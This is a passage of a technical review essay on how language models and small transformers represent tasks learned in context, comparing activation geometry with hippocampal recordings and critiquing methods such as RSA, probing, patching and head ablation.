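It applies the same penalty to the differences between left and right responses and between the two rewards.

This raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2% to 43.2%, and accuracy on the second new word from 0.45 to 0.63. Applying the penalty in the middle layers raised accuracy by 0.17, and applying it in the higher layers raised it by 0.21. In the lower layers, the gain was only 0.05, which was not significant. The lower-layer penalty also left the geometry of the later layers largely unchanged, so accuracy and geometry improved together.

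This is the preprint's best evidence for a causal role, but the training objective doesn't only favor tidy geometry. It also gives the model information about the right answers, even though it doesn't train the model to output them. To compute the objective, the researchers have to label every training trial with its hidden context, correct response and reward. The penalty on response differences then pushes the model to encode the correct response in the same way for every word and context, before that response appears in the prompt.

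Zeng and Wang could have isolated the effect of context geometry by using only the context part of the penalty. They also do not describe a shuffled-label control, which would show how much of the improvement came from this kind of training in general.

Stronger parallelism did not always bring better performance. When the penalty was applied to the higher layers, parallelism there reached about 0.87 and accuracy rose by 0.21. Training on the task raised accuracy more, by 0.32, although parallelism averaged only 0.64 across all layers. The two parallelism scores cover different layers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the models need more than parallel coding directions.

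Even with better controls, the experiment would show only that a model can use this geometry after researchers impose it. The original model might have solved the task by looking up similar stretches of the prompt, and training might have given it a new method. To find out what the original model uses, researchers would have to change its activations without changing its weights. For example, they could estimate the context direction from "baf" and "zir" trials, then move the activation for "teq" along it. If the model uses a shared context direction, its answer should flip between "right" and "left". Removing that direction just after a switch should also make inference fail more often than removing a random direction.

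### How far the likeness to the hippocampus goes

The patients performed nearly the same task, with pictures in place of words and rewards of 25 or 5 cents. Courellis analysed 36 sessions from 17 patients and recorded 494 neurons in the hippocampus. No single patient provided enough neurons, so he pooled the neurons across patients and treated them as one population.

As in the models, context CCGP and parallelism were higher in sessions with inference. The hippocampus was the only one of the six recorded brain areas where context became significantly easier to decode. Before an image appeared, context was decodable from the hippocampus only on trials that the patients went on to answer correctly.

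In the sessions without inference, however, the decoder could not identify the context significantly above chance in the patients in the main analysis, while in the models it was about 90% accurate before the word appeared. This may be because every earlier trial is still in the model's prompt, whereas the patients had to remember them. The code for the stimuli also changed only in the patients. When the patients made inferences, decoders trained to tell two pictures apart in one context worked better in the other. In the models, this generalisation was already almost perfect without inference.

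The patients' results have a pooling problem too, since some patients made inferences and others did not. However, the researchers explained the task's hidden structure to patients between sessions, and five who had not made inferences before the explanation did so afterwards. Courellis reports that learning from instructions led to a hippocampal geometry similar to the one from learning by trial and error. Researchers could also explain the two contexts to a language model at the start of the prompt, which would let them compare sessions with and without inference without changing the model's weights.

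Bernardi and colleagues also found abstract geometry in the monkey prefrontal cortex before an image appeared. They then trained a network with two hidden layers to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as large or small. A decoder could read all 35 ways of dividing the digits into two groups of four, but CCGP was significantly above chance only for the two divisions the network had learned to report. Since this geometry also occurs in the prefrontal cortex and can arise from ordinary training in a small network, finding it in a language model is weak evidence that the model works like the hippocampus in particular.

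The recordings also do not show that the brain uses the geometry to make inferences, because the researchers did not alter the neurons' activity. The result may also depend on the task. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* reports that neurons in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, did not change their responses with context when people learned and recalled different stories. The two results may be compatible, because the context in that study was a story rather than a rule for choosing a response. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) studied spatial variables in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*. They recorded hippocampal neurons while people chased prey in a virtual environment, and found that individual neurons responded to combinations of the player's position, the positions of prey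 and predators, and the direction of gaze.

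## A graph learned from the prompt, and whether the model can use it

People can learn a hidden graph, a set of points joined by lines, from the order in which they see pictures. Garvert and colleagues chose that order by a random walk on a graph, and brain scans then showed a matching structure in the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, ran a similar experiment on language models, with words instead of pictures. The words' activations came to mirror the graph, but later work suggests that simple copying explains much of this pattern, and that models mostly fail when a new task requires them to use the graph.

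### Words on a grid

The researchers arranged 16 common words at random on a 4 × 4 grid. Each word in the prompt is directly above, below, left or right of the previous one on the grid, as in "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". The model isn't given the grid, and has to continue with a neighbour of the last word. Its score is the total probability it gives to those neighbours. If the last word is "apple", its neighbours are "bird" and "house", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, it scores 0.7.

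Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1 8B. The researchers also tested four other Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and two other graphs, a ring of 10 words and a honeycomb of 30. For the ring, the prompt lists random pairs of neighbours instead of one continuous walk.

Because a word's activation changes each time it appears, they averaged it over the word's occurrences in the last 50 tokens. With enough context, the 16 averages at layer 26 formed a recognisable grid. When the graph was a ring, the averages for "apple" and "orange" lay close together in layer 6, as one would expect of two fruits, but on opposite sides in layer 26, matching their places in the graph.

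The model's score rose slowly at first and then much faster. In a later reproduction with the same model, the score reached about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 tokens. On larger grids, the model needed more context before its score began to rise quickly.

### Energy and distance

To measure the match without relying on a plot, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy:

> E = Σ A(i,j) ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over all i and j

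Here hᵢ is the average activation of word i, and A(i,j) is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It is zero when all activations are identical, even though the model would then have learned nothing about the graph.

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) divide the energy by the same sum taken over all pairs of words, not only neighbours. They also compute a distance correlation, which compares the distance between each pair of activations with the number of steps between the two words on the graph. This is RSA with graph distances as the hypothesis matrix.

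An invented chain of three words, A–B–C, shows how the measures differ. Suppose that each activation is a single number:

| A, B, C | Energy | Normalised energy | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 4 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 10 | 0.83 | −0.5 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

In the first row, the two links each have a squared distance of 1, and the formula counts each link in both directions, so the energy is 4. Shrinking everything by a factor of ten cuts the energy to 0.04 without improving the order. The other two measures don't change. When all three activations are identical, the distances don't vary, so there is nothing to correlate and this case can't be mistaken for a perfect match.

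Park's group also repeated their analysis with standardised activations, which rules out the degenerate case, and got similar but noisier results. In their main results, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the score began to rise quickly. The group concludes that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict the next word. But this timing would also fit two separate processes, one of which needs more context than the other.

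### What the plots add and hide

The grid pictures come from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. A plot of the first two components shows activations with 4,096 coordinates in two dimensions.

Park and colleagues prove that if activations minimise the Dirichlet energy while keeping a minimum spread in several directions, their principal components give the graph's spectral embedding, a standard way of drawing it. For the three-word chain, the first component places the words in their correct order, at −1, 0 and 1 (up to scale). The model's first two components had cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.95 with the spectral embeddings of the grid and ring, and about 0.75 with that of the honeycomb. The plots' resemblance to the graphs is therefore not just luck, but activations can have these components without the model searching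 for low energy.

The usual plots, which show only the first two components, can also miss structure that the model has learned. In one experiment, the researchers arranged the seven days of the week on a ring in a new order. The model's predictions followed the ordinary order early in the prompt and the new one after enough context. The first two components still showed the ordinary week, while the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

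To test whether the model uses the components, the researchers changed the last word's position along them to match the average for another word. On the grid, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the other word 17% of the time without intervention, 57% after they changed two components, and 68% after they changed three. On the ring, the figures were 20%, 61% and 77%. The researchers call this a strong but incomplete causal relationship.

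However, the same components also help distinguish the words. If later layers now process "apple" as "sand", the model could repeat a word that followed "sand" earlier in the prompt, without using a map.

### Copying the neighbours

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that the model solves the task by copying a word that followed the current word earlier in the prompt. Any such word is a correct answer because consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours in the graph. Induction heads can retrieve it with the help of previous-token heads, which add information about the preceding word to each position.

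Arditi disabled heads in Llama-3.1 8B by setting their outputs to zero. Disabling the top four induction heads lowered the score from about 0.90 to 0.60, and disabling the top 32 lowered it to 0.40. Disabling the top 32 previous-token heads lowered it to 0.30, while disabling 32 random heads left it at about 0.85. The grid was still visible in the PCA plot when the induction heads were disabled, but it broke up when the previous-token heads were disabled.

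Arditi's explanation is that previous-token heads mix each word's activation with that of a neighbour, so a word's average contains a little of all its neighbours. The three-word chain again shows the effect. Suppose the words start with unrelated activations a, b and c, which have length 1 and are at right angles. Adding to each the average of its neighbours gives

> a′ = a + b
> b′ = b + (a + c)/2
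> c′ = c + b

Now b′ lies exactly halfway between a′ and c′, so the three points form a chain in the right order. The normalised energy has dropped from 0.67 to 0.33, the lowest value possible for this graph. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors, and one round of mixing produced a clear grid in the plot. This is a simplification, because real attention heads transform the previous word's activation before adding it.

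Park and colleagues had considered and rejected copying as an explanation. They compared the model with a perfect copier, which answers correctly whenever the current word has appeared before. With 50 words drawn at random, this copier would be right 64% of the time after 50 tokens. The model's score rose more slowly and in two distinct phases. A copier that had to see a word twice did not match the model's scores either. But this is evidence only against copiers that work perfectly after one or two occurrences, and induction heads may need many repetitions before they dominate the model's output.

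A better objection to Arditi's account is that the grid becomes clear only late in the prompt, although previous-token heads work from the start. Park's averages always cover the last 50 tokens, so they contain about as much direct mixing after 200 tokens as after 1,400. Arditi acknowledges the problem and points to *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), a theoretical paper in which the activations gradually approach the graph's structure as the context grows and from layer to layer.

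*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) tested whether the geometry is only a by-product. Removing a three-dimensional subspace that contained the grid lowered the score from 89% to 70%, while removing a random one had no effect. Disabling 32 copying heads lowered the score to 28%, and also removing the grid subspace lowered it to 20%, barely above the 18.8% expected from guessing. The model therefore seems to use something in this subspace, though most of its performance depends on the heads. As with Park's intervention, the model could be using the identity of the current word, which a copying mechanism also needs.

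### Two graphs and unseen steps

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, also used Llama-3.1 8B. They put walks on a grid and walks on a ring into the same prompt, in 100-token segments. In one version, both graphs used the same 16 words. When the two graphs were equally common, PCA plots showed them in orthogonal subspaces. The researchers argue that copying would have produced a single blend of the two.

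Principal components are always orthogonal to one another, which weakens this argument. A blend might also show both graphs, since the main directions of variation could reflect both if each word's average contains some of its grid neighbours and some of its ring neighbours. Running Arditi's mixing step on the combined graph would settle this. Their energy measure doesn't support the argument either. On the ring, it rose from 0.785 with a short context to 0.828 after 1,400 tokens, and by their definition a higher value means a worse match.

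They also took the final activation from a prompt about one graph and patched it into a prompt about the other that ended with the same word. In late layers, this almost completely transferred the model's preference for that word's neighbours in the first graph, even for links that had never occurred in the second prompt. But the activation came from the first prompt, where the model could have seen those links and copied them.

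Kowalyshyn and colleagues' steering experiment is harder to explain by copying. They subtracted the average activation for ring prompts from the average for grid prompts, then added five times the difference to the activations for new ring prompts. This produced 45% of the full shift towards the grid's neighbours, while random directions and directions from shuffled labels did almost nothing. A single direction can't encode the neighbours of every word, so it probably selects between sets of links the model has already stored. The effect was much weaker for links not shown in the prompt. They conclude that copying and a representation of the graph work in parallel.

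The best evidence against pure copying comes from a task with hidden nodes. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), the walk again moves over a 4 × 4 grid, but each node has four possible words and shows one at random. The researchers left some transitions between words out of the prompt, and the model still predicted them, so it couldn't have copied those exact pairs. It might have used a looser form of copying, in which it predicts after "rain" whatever followed other words with similar neighbours. That would require the model to represent words from the same node similarly, so the geometry would help to produce the answer in this task.

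### Asking the model to use the grid

Predicting the next word of a walk requires only a list of neighbours, so Lepori and colleagues set tasks that require more. They tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo 2 13B on grids and lines of 16 and 25 words. As the context grew, normalised energy generally fell and distance correlation rose, which confirmed Park's finding in newer models. In a few cases, the structure appeared early and then deteriorated.

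The easier test still requires predicting the next word but varies where the walk appears. In one condition, the walk is part of the model's own unfinished reply, which the model only has to continue. In the other, the walk is in the user's message, and a few formatting tokens separate it from the answer. The models reliably gave a neighbouring word in the first condition and struggled in the second, although their activations matched the graph equally well in both.

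Copying offers a simple explanation. Induction heads start from the current token, which in the second condition belongs to the reply format instead of the walk, so the model would first have to retrieve the walk's last word. The result shows that good geometry doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but explaining it doesn't require assuming that the model has a sophisticated map it fails to use.

In the harder test, which the researchers call adaptive world modelling, the walk is followed by demonstrations of a rule. Each demonstration pairs a word with the one a fixed number of steps away, for example two rows below, and the model must apply the rule to a new word. Most prompts have ten demonstrations. The researchers used 1,000 assignments of words to positions for each condition, and chose the context length at which the activations best matched the graph.

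All four models did badly. Their best results on grids were about 40%, for the one-step and two-step rules on the smaller grid, which is hardly better than guessing. For the one-step rule, Lepori and colleagues calculate that choosing a random neighbour would be right 33% of the time. For the two-step rule, only eight words on the smaller grid have another word two rows below, and the prompt demonstrates six of these pairs, which use 12 of the 16 words. A model that guessed among the three remaining words other than the query would also be right a third of the time.

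The demonstrations establish which way is down, but the random walk doesn't, nor does it indicate that the demonstrations refer to it. The models could therefore have misunderstood the task. When the prompt gave each word's coordinates, accuracy was usually much higher, and above 75% for some models on the smaller grid, so the models could learn the rules. However, giving the coordinates also makes the task easier, because the model no longer has to infer the grid and can apply the rule as arithmetic on numbers in the prompt. Neither longer walks nor prompts with three complete examples of the task helped, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely.

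They then compared the same words' activations in the walk and in the demonstrations, and found that the activations matched the graph less well in the demonstrations. They take this as a sign that the model doesn't carry the structure over to the new task. Arditi's account would also predict this loss, because a word in the demonstrations no longer follows one of its neighbours in the graph, so a previous-token head mixes in information from a word that isn't a neighbour.

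The grid may also form too late in the network for the early layers that process the demonstrations to use it. Lepori and colleagues suggest using training or intervention to make the information available to earlier layers, but they did not test this. They describe the representations as largely inert, the term Li's group used for task information that could be decoded but not transferred. "Inert for these tasks" would be fairer, since Ransome's result suggests that the representations contribute to next-word prediction.

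Writing out intermediate steps helps somewhat. The researchers gave the task to four 2025 models that reason in text before they answer: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates. Hints about the size of the grid and the kind of rule improved performance but did not make it perfect. The researchers had no access to the models' activations, so they could not check whether a model failed because it had not represented the grid or because it had not used its representation.

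### Following beliefs through a story

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, studied a geometry that changes as the model reads. In one of their stories, a boy falls down a dark hole, finds creatures trapped in a cave and frees them. After each sentence, the researchers asked Llama-3.1 8B how happy, sad, angry, surprising, fearful or disgusting the story was, from 0 to 10. They converted the probabilities of the possible ratings into one score:

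> y = (1/10) Σ i p(i), summed over i from 0 to 10

If the model gives 60% to a rating of 8 and 40% to a rating of 6, the score is 0.72. The researchers call the six scores after each sentence a belief state, and the sequence of states is the story's trajectory. In the example, happiness drops when the boy falls and recovers after the rescue.

They describe these scores as beliefs in the Bayesian sense, but a score doesn't separate how sad the model judges the story to be from how certain it is. A score of 0.5 could mean that the model is certain the story is moderately sad, or that it can't tell whether the story is very sad or not sad at all. The spread of the probabilities would distinguish these cases, but the average discards it. The model also isn't inferring a task from demonstrations here, so this is in-context learning only in a broad sense.

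The researchers collected activations separately, while the model read each story without any question about emotions. Linear probes at layer 9 predicted the scores for new stories with a typical error of 0.09. The activations therefore contain information about a story's mood before anyone asks about it, although some of that information could come from individual words such as "scared".

They next mapped the scores and the activations into low-dimensional spaces and measured the distances between emotions in each. The two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.92, and both resembled distances based on people's ratings of how pleasant and how arousing emotions are. For six arbitrary concepts, including animals and magic, the correlation between scores and activations was still 0.71. Some agreement is expected because the researchers located each concept using the story passages with the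 highest scores for it. If the saddest passages are also among the angriest, sadness and anger will lie close together in both spaces.

To test the activations, the researchers added a direction for an emotion while the model read a story, which changed the model's later ratings. Directions taken from the probes had to be added at seven layers at once, because the effect of changing one layer disappeared within a few layers. A direction computed as the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of stories worked at a single layer.

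Steering towards sadness also raised anger and lowered happiness. The size of such side effects correlated with how close the two concepts were in the space of ratings, at 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for genres. For the arbitrary concepts, distance did not predict the side effects. The geometry therefore helps predict what an intervention will do, but the side effects could also arise because the steering directions overlap. If sad stories tend to contain anger, a direction computed from them will contain some anger too.

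These interventions also push activations in a straight line, whereas the trajectories follow a curved surface. A companion paper, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), accounts for the curvature when steering. It reports that distances between points on the surface match the differences between the output probabilities those points produce, including in new tasks the model learns from its prompt.

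## Small models whose tasks are known exactly

Nobody knows exactly how a large language model performs a task from its prompt, so researchers can't check whether their methods find the right mechanism. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains. Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided it in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying common neuroscience methods to a computer chip, which engineers understand completely. For in-context learning, the nearest equivalents are small transformers that researchers train on tasks they design themselves.

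### A chip in place of a brain

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I. Another team had already mapped its 3,510 transistors and built a simulator, so Jonas and Kording could record from every transistor and remove any of them. They studied three behaviours, the start-up sequences of the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

They first removed transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. These 385 perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that one game happens to need, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". The activity of some transistors also varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they have no direct role in setting it.

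Analysing all the transistors together gave more accurate results. The researchers reduced the transistors' activity to six components and compared them with 25 known signals. Some components matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real parts of the chip's operation, but finding them doesn't explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

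Researchers could make the same mistakes with attention heads, since a head can be necessary for antonyms without representing them. But the study tested neither RSA nor anything like activation patching. Jonas and Kording also acknowledge that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of starting a whole game. Studies of in-context learning come closer to that condition, because researchers can use prompts that differ only in the task.

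Researchers know the task a small transformer is trained on and can compute the best possible prediction. Unlike the chip's mechanism, though, the transformer's comes from training, and researchers still have to find it.

### Inferring which of two chains is at work

A simple kind of task uses Markov chains, random sequences in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. Suppose a model has learned two chains over the symbols A and B. One, the steady chain, repeats the current symbol 80% of the time, and the other, the restless chain, repeats it 40% of the time. The two chains are equally common, and A and B are equally common within each.

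A repeat is twice as probable under the steady chain (0.8 / 0.4), and a change is a third as probable (0.2 / 0.6). At each step, the ideal model multiplies the odds of the steady chain by 2 or 1/3, then averages the two chains' predictions, as in the Bayesian account. A model without the chains' transition probabilities can instead count what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. If m of n earlier occurrences were followed by a repeat, a standard estimate of the probability of a repeat is (m + 1) / (n + 2).

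| Sequence so far | Probability of the steady chain | Chance of a repeat, from the known chains | Chance of a repeat, from counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| AA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| AAA | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| AAAB | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| AAABB | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The fourth row shows the difference between the two methods. Counting can't yet predict what follows B, because nothing has followed it, while the model that knows the chains can use what it learned from A. But if the true chain repeats 95% of the time, that model will settle on the steady chain and keep predicting 80%, while counting will eventually get close to 95%.

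A task vector for the two known chains needs to encode only one number, the probability in the second column. It could equivalently encode the log odds, which change by a fixed amount with each pair of neighbouring symbols. A repeat adds 0.69 and a change subtracts 1.10. After AAABB, which has three repeats and one change, the log odds are 0.98, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. A network could therefore compute the vector by giving each pair a value and adding the values.

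### A circuit for retrieving and a circuit for counting

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* studies the same problem with ten symbols and many chains. The researchers drew K chains at random and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next symbol in sequences from them. They compared the network's predictions with those of ideal predictors that either have access to the K chains or use only counts from the sequence.

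In both circuits, the first attention layer retrieves the previous symbol, so each position has information about a pair. The counting circuit is the statistical induction head, whose second attention layer averages what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. In the retrieving circuit, the task recognition head, the second attention layer averages over the whole sequence:

> φ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)
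> prediction = ψ(sₙ, φ)

The first MLP computes a vector λ for each pair of symbols. The average of these vectors, φ, is the task vector, and the second MLP, ψ, combines it with the current symbol to predict the next one. In the two-chain example, λ could be 0.69 for a repeat and −1.10 for a change. The exact probability also depends on the number of pairs, which cannot be recovered from the average, so the network would have to get that number from somewhere else.

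The circuit needs the MLP. If λ were just the sum of one term for the previous symbol and another for the current one, its average would depend only on how common each symbol is. In the example, A and B are equally common in both chains, so the average would be the same for both chains. An explanation based only on attention heads would therefore leave out a necessary step.

To trace the circuits, the researchers replaced the signal on each connection with its average and measured how much the predictions changed. With minor alterations, networks restricted to the traced connections kept much of their performance. This is better evidence than removing one component, because it tests whether the proposed mechanism is enough to perform the task.

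Which circuit the network uses depends on the number of training chains and the length of training. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network learns to retrieve them. With more, it first learns to count but may later switch to retrieval. Extrapolating from how long the switch takes, the researchers estimate that the network never switches above about 7,000 chains. Extrapolating from the share of chains it memorises gives a threshold of about 5,000.

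Near the lower limit, chance determines whether a network develops the counting circuit. The researchers trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains from different random starting weights, and each either developed the circuit quickly or never did. They attribute this to competition between the circuits, in which whichever predicts better early on leaves less error for the other to learn from. Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing the counting circuit's learning doubled the limit, and speeding up retrieval by giving the network the chain's identity raised it about tenfold. A task therefore doesn't determine the mechanism, even for networks that differ only in their starting weights.

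The task recognition head can sometimes generalise to new chains, so a task vector does not prove retrieval either. In a simplified version of the circuit, generalising required a large variety of training chains and a vector with at least about 100 dimensions, enough to hold the probabilities for every pair of ten symbols.

### Task identity or pair statistics

The researchers tested the task vector by patching. In a network trained on 128 chains, they recorded the second attention layer's output on a sequence from one chain, then inserted it while the network read a sequence from another chain. The network's predictions then matched those of an ideal predictor that infers the chain from the first sequence but takes the current symbol from the second.

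This test is stricter than the transfer experiments in language models, which mostly measure whether the right answer appears, because the researchers could compare all ten output probabilities with the correct ones. But the result does not show what the vector encodes. The network would make similar predictions whether the vector contained the probability of each known chain or a summary of the pairs in the sequence, from which the second MLP could infer the chain.

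To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers trained two linear decoders on the task vectors, one to identify the chain and the other to recover the pair statistics. Comparing the decoders' accuracy alone would be weak evidence, because a vector that represents either the chain or the pair statistics also contains information about the other. For example, the pair statistics of a long sequence nearly determine which chain produced it.

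They therefore built two reference sets of vectors, one optimised for each purpose, and trained further decoders to read each kind of information from the vectors optimised for the other. This gives a scale for the transformer's own decoding loss (its error):

> score = (transformer's loss − best loss) / (cross-trained loss − best loss)

The best loss comes from vectors optimised for the information in question, and the cross-trained loss comes from vectors optimised for the other kind. Suppose the best loss for identifying the chain is 0.2 and the cross-trained loss is 0.6. If the transformer's loss is 0.3, its score is 0.25, so its vectors are much better suited to identifying the chain than vectors optimised for pair statistics. A score above 1 would mean that they are worse suited.

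The score was above 1 for pair statistics in every network tested, but below 1 for chain identity as long as the network was large enough for the number of chains. The researchers conclude that the vector represents the probabilities of the known chains.

The comparison is a useful model for decoding studies because it helps show how much information one should expect to find by accident. However, the researchers tested the identity decoder on familiar chains and the statistics decoder on new ones, which a network that memorises chains may represent poorly anyway. They also used linear decoders, which could miss information that the network's own MLP readout could use. Together, the comparison and the patching result are still good evidence for a vector of task probabilities, but only in networks that retrieve.

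### Known tasks in a plane, new tasks outside it

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, define task vectors directly from a model's activations. For each task, they take the average activation after a long sequence and subtract the average over all tasks. With two tasks, the vectors are θ and −θ. A model that gives the first task a probability of 0.73 should then be at 0.73θ − 0.27θ, or 0.46θ. More generally, they predict that

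> activation ≈ overall average + Σ p(k) θₖ + a vector for the current token

where p(k) is the probability of task k given the sequence so far.

The researchers tested this on small transformers, each trained on one kind of task, either rolls of a biased die, linear regression, or Markov chains with six symbols. For a model trained on three tasks of the same kind, the vectors form the corners of a triangle. As predicted, the activation moved from the middle towards the correct corner as evidence accumulated, and its position closely followed the exact probabilities. The fit forces the weights to be positive and add up to 1, but the researchers report that this constraint does not explain the agreement.

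The formula fits the middle layers best. In the last layer of the Markov-chain model, about half of the variation that the task and the current token could explain came from particular combinations of the two. This is expected near the output, where the model has to compute what the particular chain predicts after the current symbol.

To test whether the model uses the triangle, the researchers moved activations to random points inside it and computed the prediction each mixture should produce. In the Markov-chain model, the average divergence from that prediction fell from 0.23 to 0.06. When they assigned the wrong corners within the same plane, the divergence stayed between 0.14 and 0.20, so later layers respond to the specific corners, not just to any change in the plane.

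A new task may not be a mixture of the known ones. A six-sided die has five probabilities that can vary freely, so mixtures of three known dice cover only a small part of the possibilities, and a plane has too few dimensions to represent all the rest. Yan and colleagues prove under certain assumptions that when tasks vary in many more ways than the plane can represent, a model has to leave the plane to predict new tasks accurately, but they do not prove in which direction.

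To study this, they trained models on three common tasks, which made up 90% of the data, and a varying number of rare ones. As the number of rare tasks grew, the models changed from retrieving known tasks to learning new ones from the sequence. The models' activations on new tasks also became nearly orthogonal to the plane of the common tasks. This orthogonality alone is weak evidence, because most directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly orthogonal to any given plane.

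The researchers therefore subtracted the activation's component in this plane. In a separate intervention, they subtracted its component in a second subspace that they had identified as important for new tasks. The table shows how much of the benefit of context each intervention removed. Values above 100% mean the model did worse than it would have without context.

| Model | Plane: common tasks | Plane: new tasks | Second subspace: common tasks | Second subspace: new tasks |
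|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

The left half of the table is better evidence that the two abilities are separate. For the right half, the researchers searched for the second subspace only among directions orthogonal to the plane, so its small effect on the common tasks is partly a result of how they chose it. They also optimised it on data from the rare tasks, so a random subspace is a weak control. And they subtracted more than the whole component, which reverses the signal instead of just removing it.

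Both 2026 studies found that a greater variety of training tasks favours learning from the sequence over retrieval, but they explain this differently. Yan and colleagues found that this shift towards learning from the sequence disappeared, over the range they could test, when they kept the amount of data for each rare task constant. Making the model wider only delayed the shift. They therefore attribute it to limited data for each task rather than limited capacity. This fits the lower limit in *Distinct mechanisms*, where memorising more chains takes longer. *Distinct mechanisms* attributes the upper limit mainly to the second MLP's capacity, and that limit may lie outside the range that Yan and colleagues tested.

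They also found a task for which the definition fails. Each sequence contains a string of balanced brackets scattered among random symbols. To predict the brackets, the model has to remember how earlier ones match up, and its activations encode the whole bracket string so far. The number of open brackets leaves 58–84% of their variation unexplained, while the whole string leaves about 3%. A researcher could still average activations over these sequences and call the result a task vector, but it would not summarise what the model has inferred. A similar check would be useful in language models, especially for counting and list tasks, where transfer often fails.

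### Simple features can hide complex ones

When the task is known, researchers can also check whether similarity scores reflect what a network computes. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Representation biases* that these scores can be seriously misleading, drawing mainly on experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*.

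In one experiment, a small network received 32 binary inputs and had to report two features. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation in the activations just before the output, while the hard one explained only about 5%.

An invented example shows what this does to RSA. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. The four combinations give these cosine similarities:

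| Pairs | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Same easy feature, different hard feature | 0.8 |
| Different easy feature, same hard feature | −0.8 |
| Both different | −1 |

There are two pairs of each kind. The Spearman correlation with a hypothesis matrix for the easy feature is 0.87, the highest possible with these ties. The correlation for the hard feature is exactly 0, although a readout that uses only the second coordinate would make no errors. A linear probe would find both features, so using one alongside RSA would reveal the problem if the researcher thought to test for the hard feature.

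The bias also affects comparisons between networks. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, while networks trained only on the hard feature did not look especially similar to one another. One reason is that networks learn easy features first. Another is that they can compute a hard feature in several ways, which produce different patterns of activation. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

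A researcher can't correct for this by assuming that simple features always dominate. Some image classifiers represented colour, the easiest feature, most strongly, while others represented shape more strongly. In transformers trained to output several features in sequence, the earlier ones tended to explain more of the variation near the output. In studies of in-context learning, a low RSA score for the task, or a high one for the prompt's format, is therefore weak evidence of which matters more to the answer.

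Intervening on the activations partly solves this problem. In the network with two features, the researchers could flip its answer about either feature without changing the other, and flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change to the activations. But Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose what to change with the same methods that favour strong signals. They recommend checking whether the known features account for all of the system's behaviour. If a researcher removed the easy feature, for example, the network would still report the hard one correctly, which would show her that something was missing. When Yan and colleagues removed the task vectors from their models, the models could still handle new tasks, which similarly suggested that the vectors were not the full explanation.

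In the worst case, even this may not be enough to find what is missing. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate step contains the relevant information, but in a form designed to be unreadable, so a system doesn't have to represent the information it uses in a simple format. The example is less relevant to what trained networks are likely to do, since such computation is too slow for many practical uses.

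### Do the results apply to large models?

Findings from small models may not apply to large ones. A two-layer network trained only on Markov chains never has to handle antonyms, instructions and translation with the same weights. Its tasks are also clearly separate, but nobody can list the tasks in a large model's training data or say how common each one is. Without that information, researchers can't compute the ideal probabilities or be sure that a task is new to the model.

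This objection weakens claims about mechanisms more than it weakens checks on methods. If RSA misses a feature that a small network certainly uses, it could also miss one in a large network. Jonas and Kording make a similar argument about chips and brains. Success in a small model is less informative, because the method may fail in a larger model for reasons that don't arise in the small one.

Patching in an activation can switch the task both in small transformers and in models with billions of parameters. Induction heads also occur in both, but Yin and Steinhardt's results suggest that they matter less than function-vector heads for few-shot tasks in larger language models. The full retrieving circuit is known only from small transformers, and the evidence from cross-trained decoders and the limits on the number of training tasks also come only from them.

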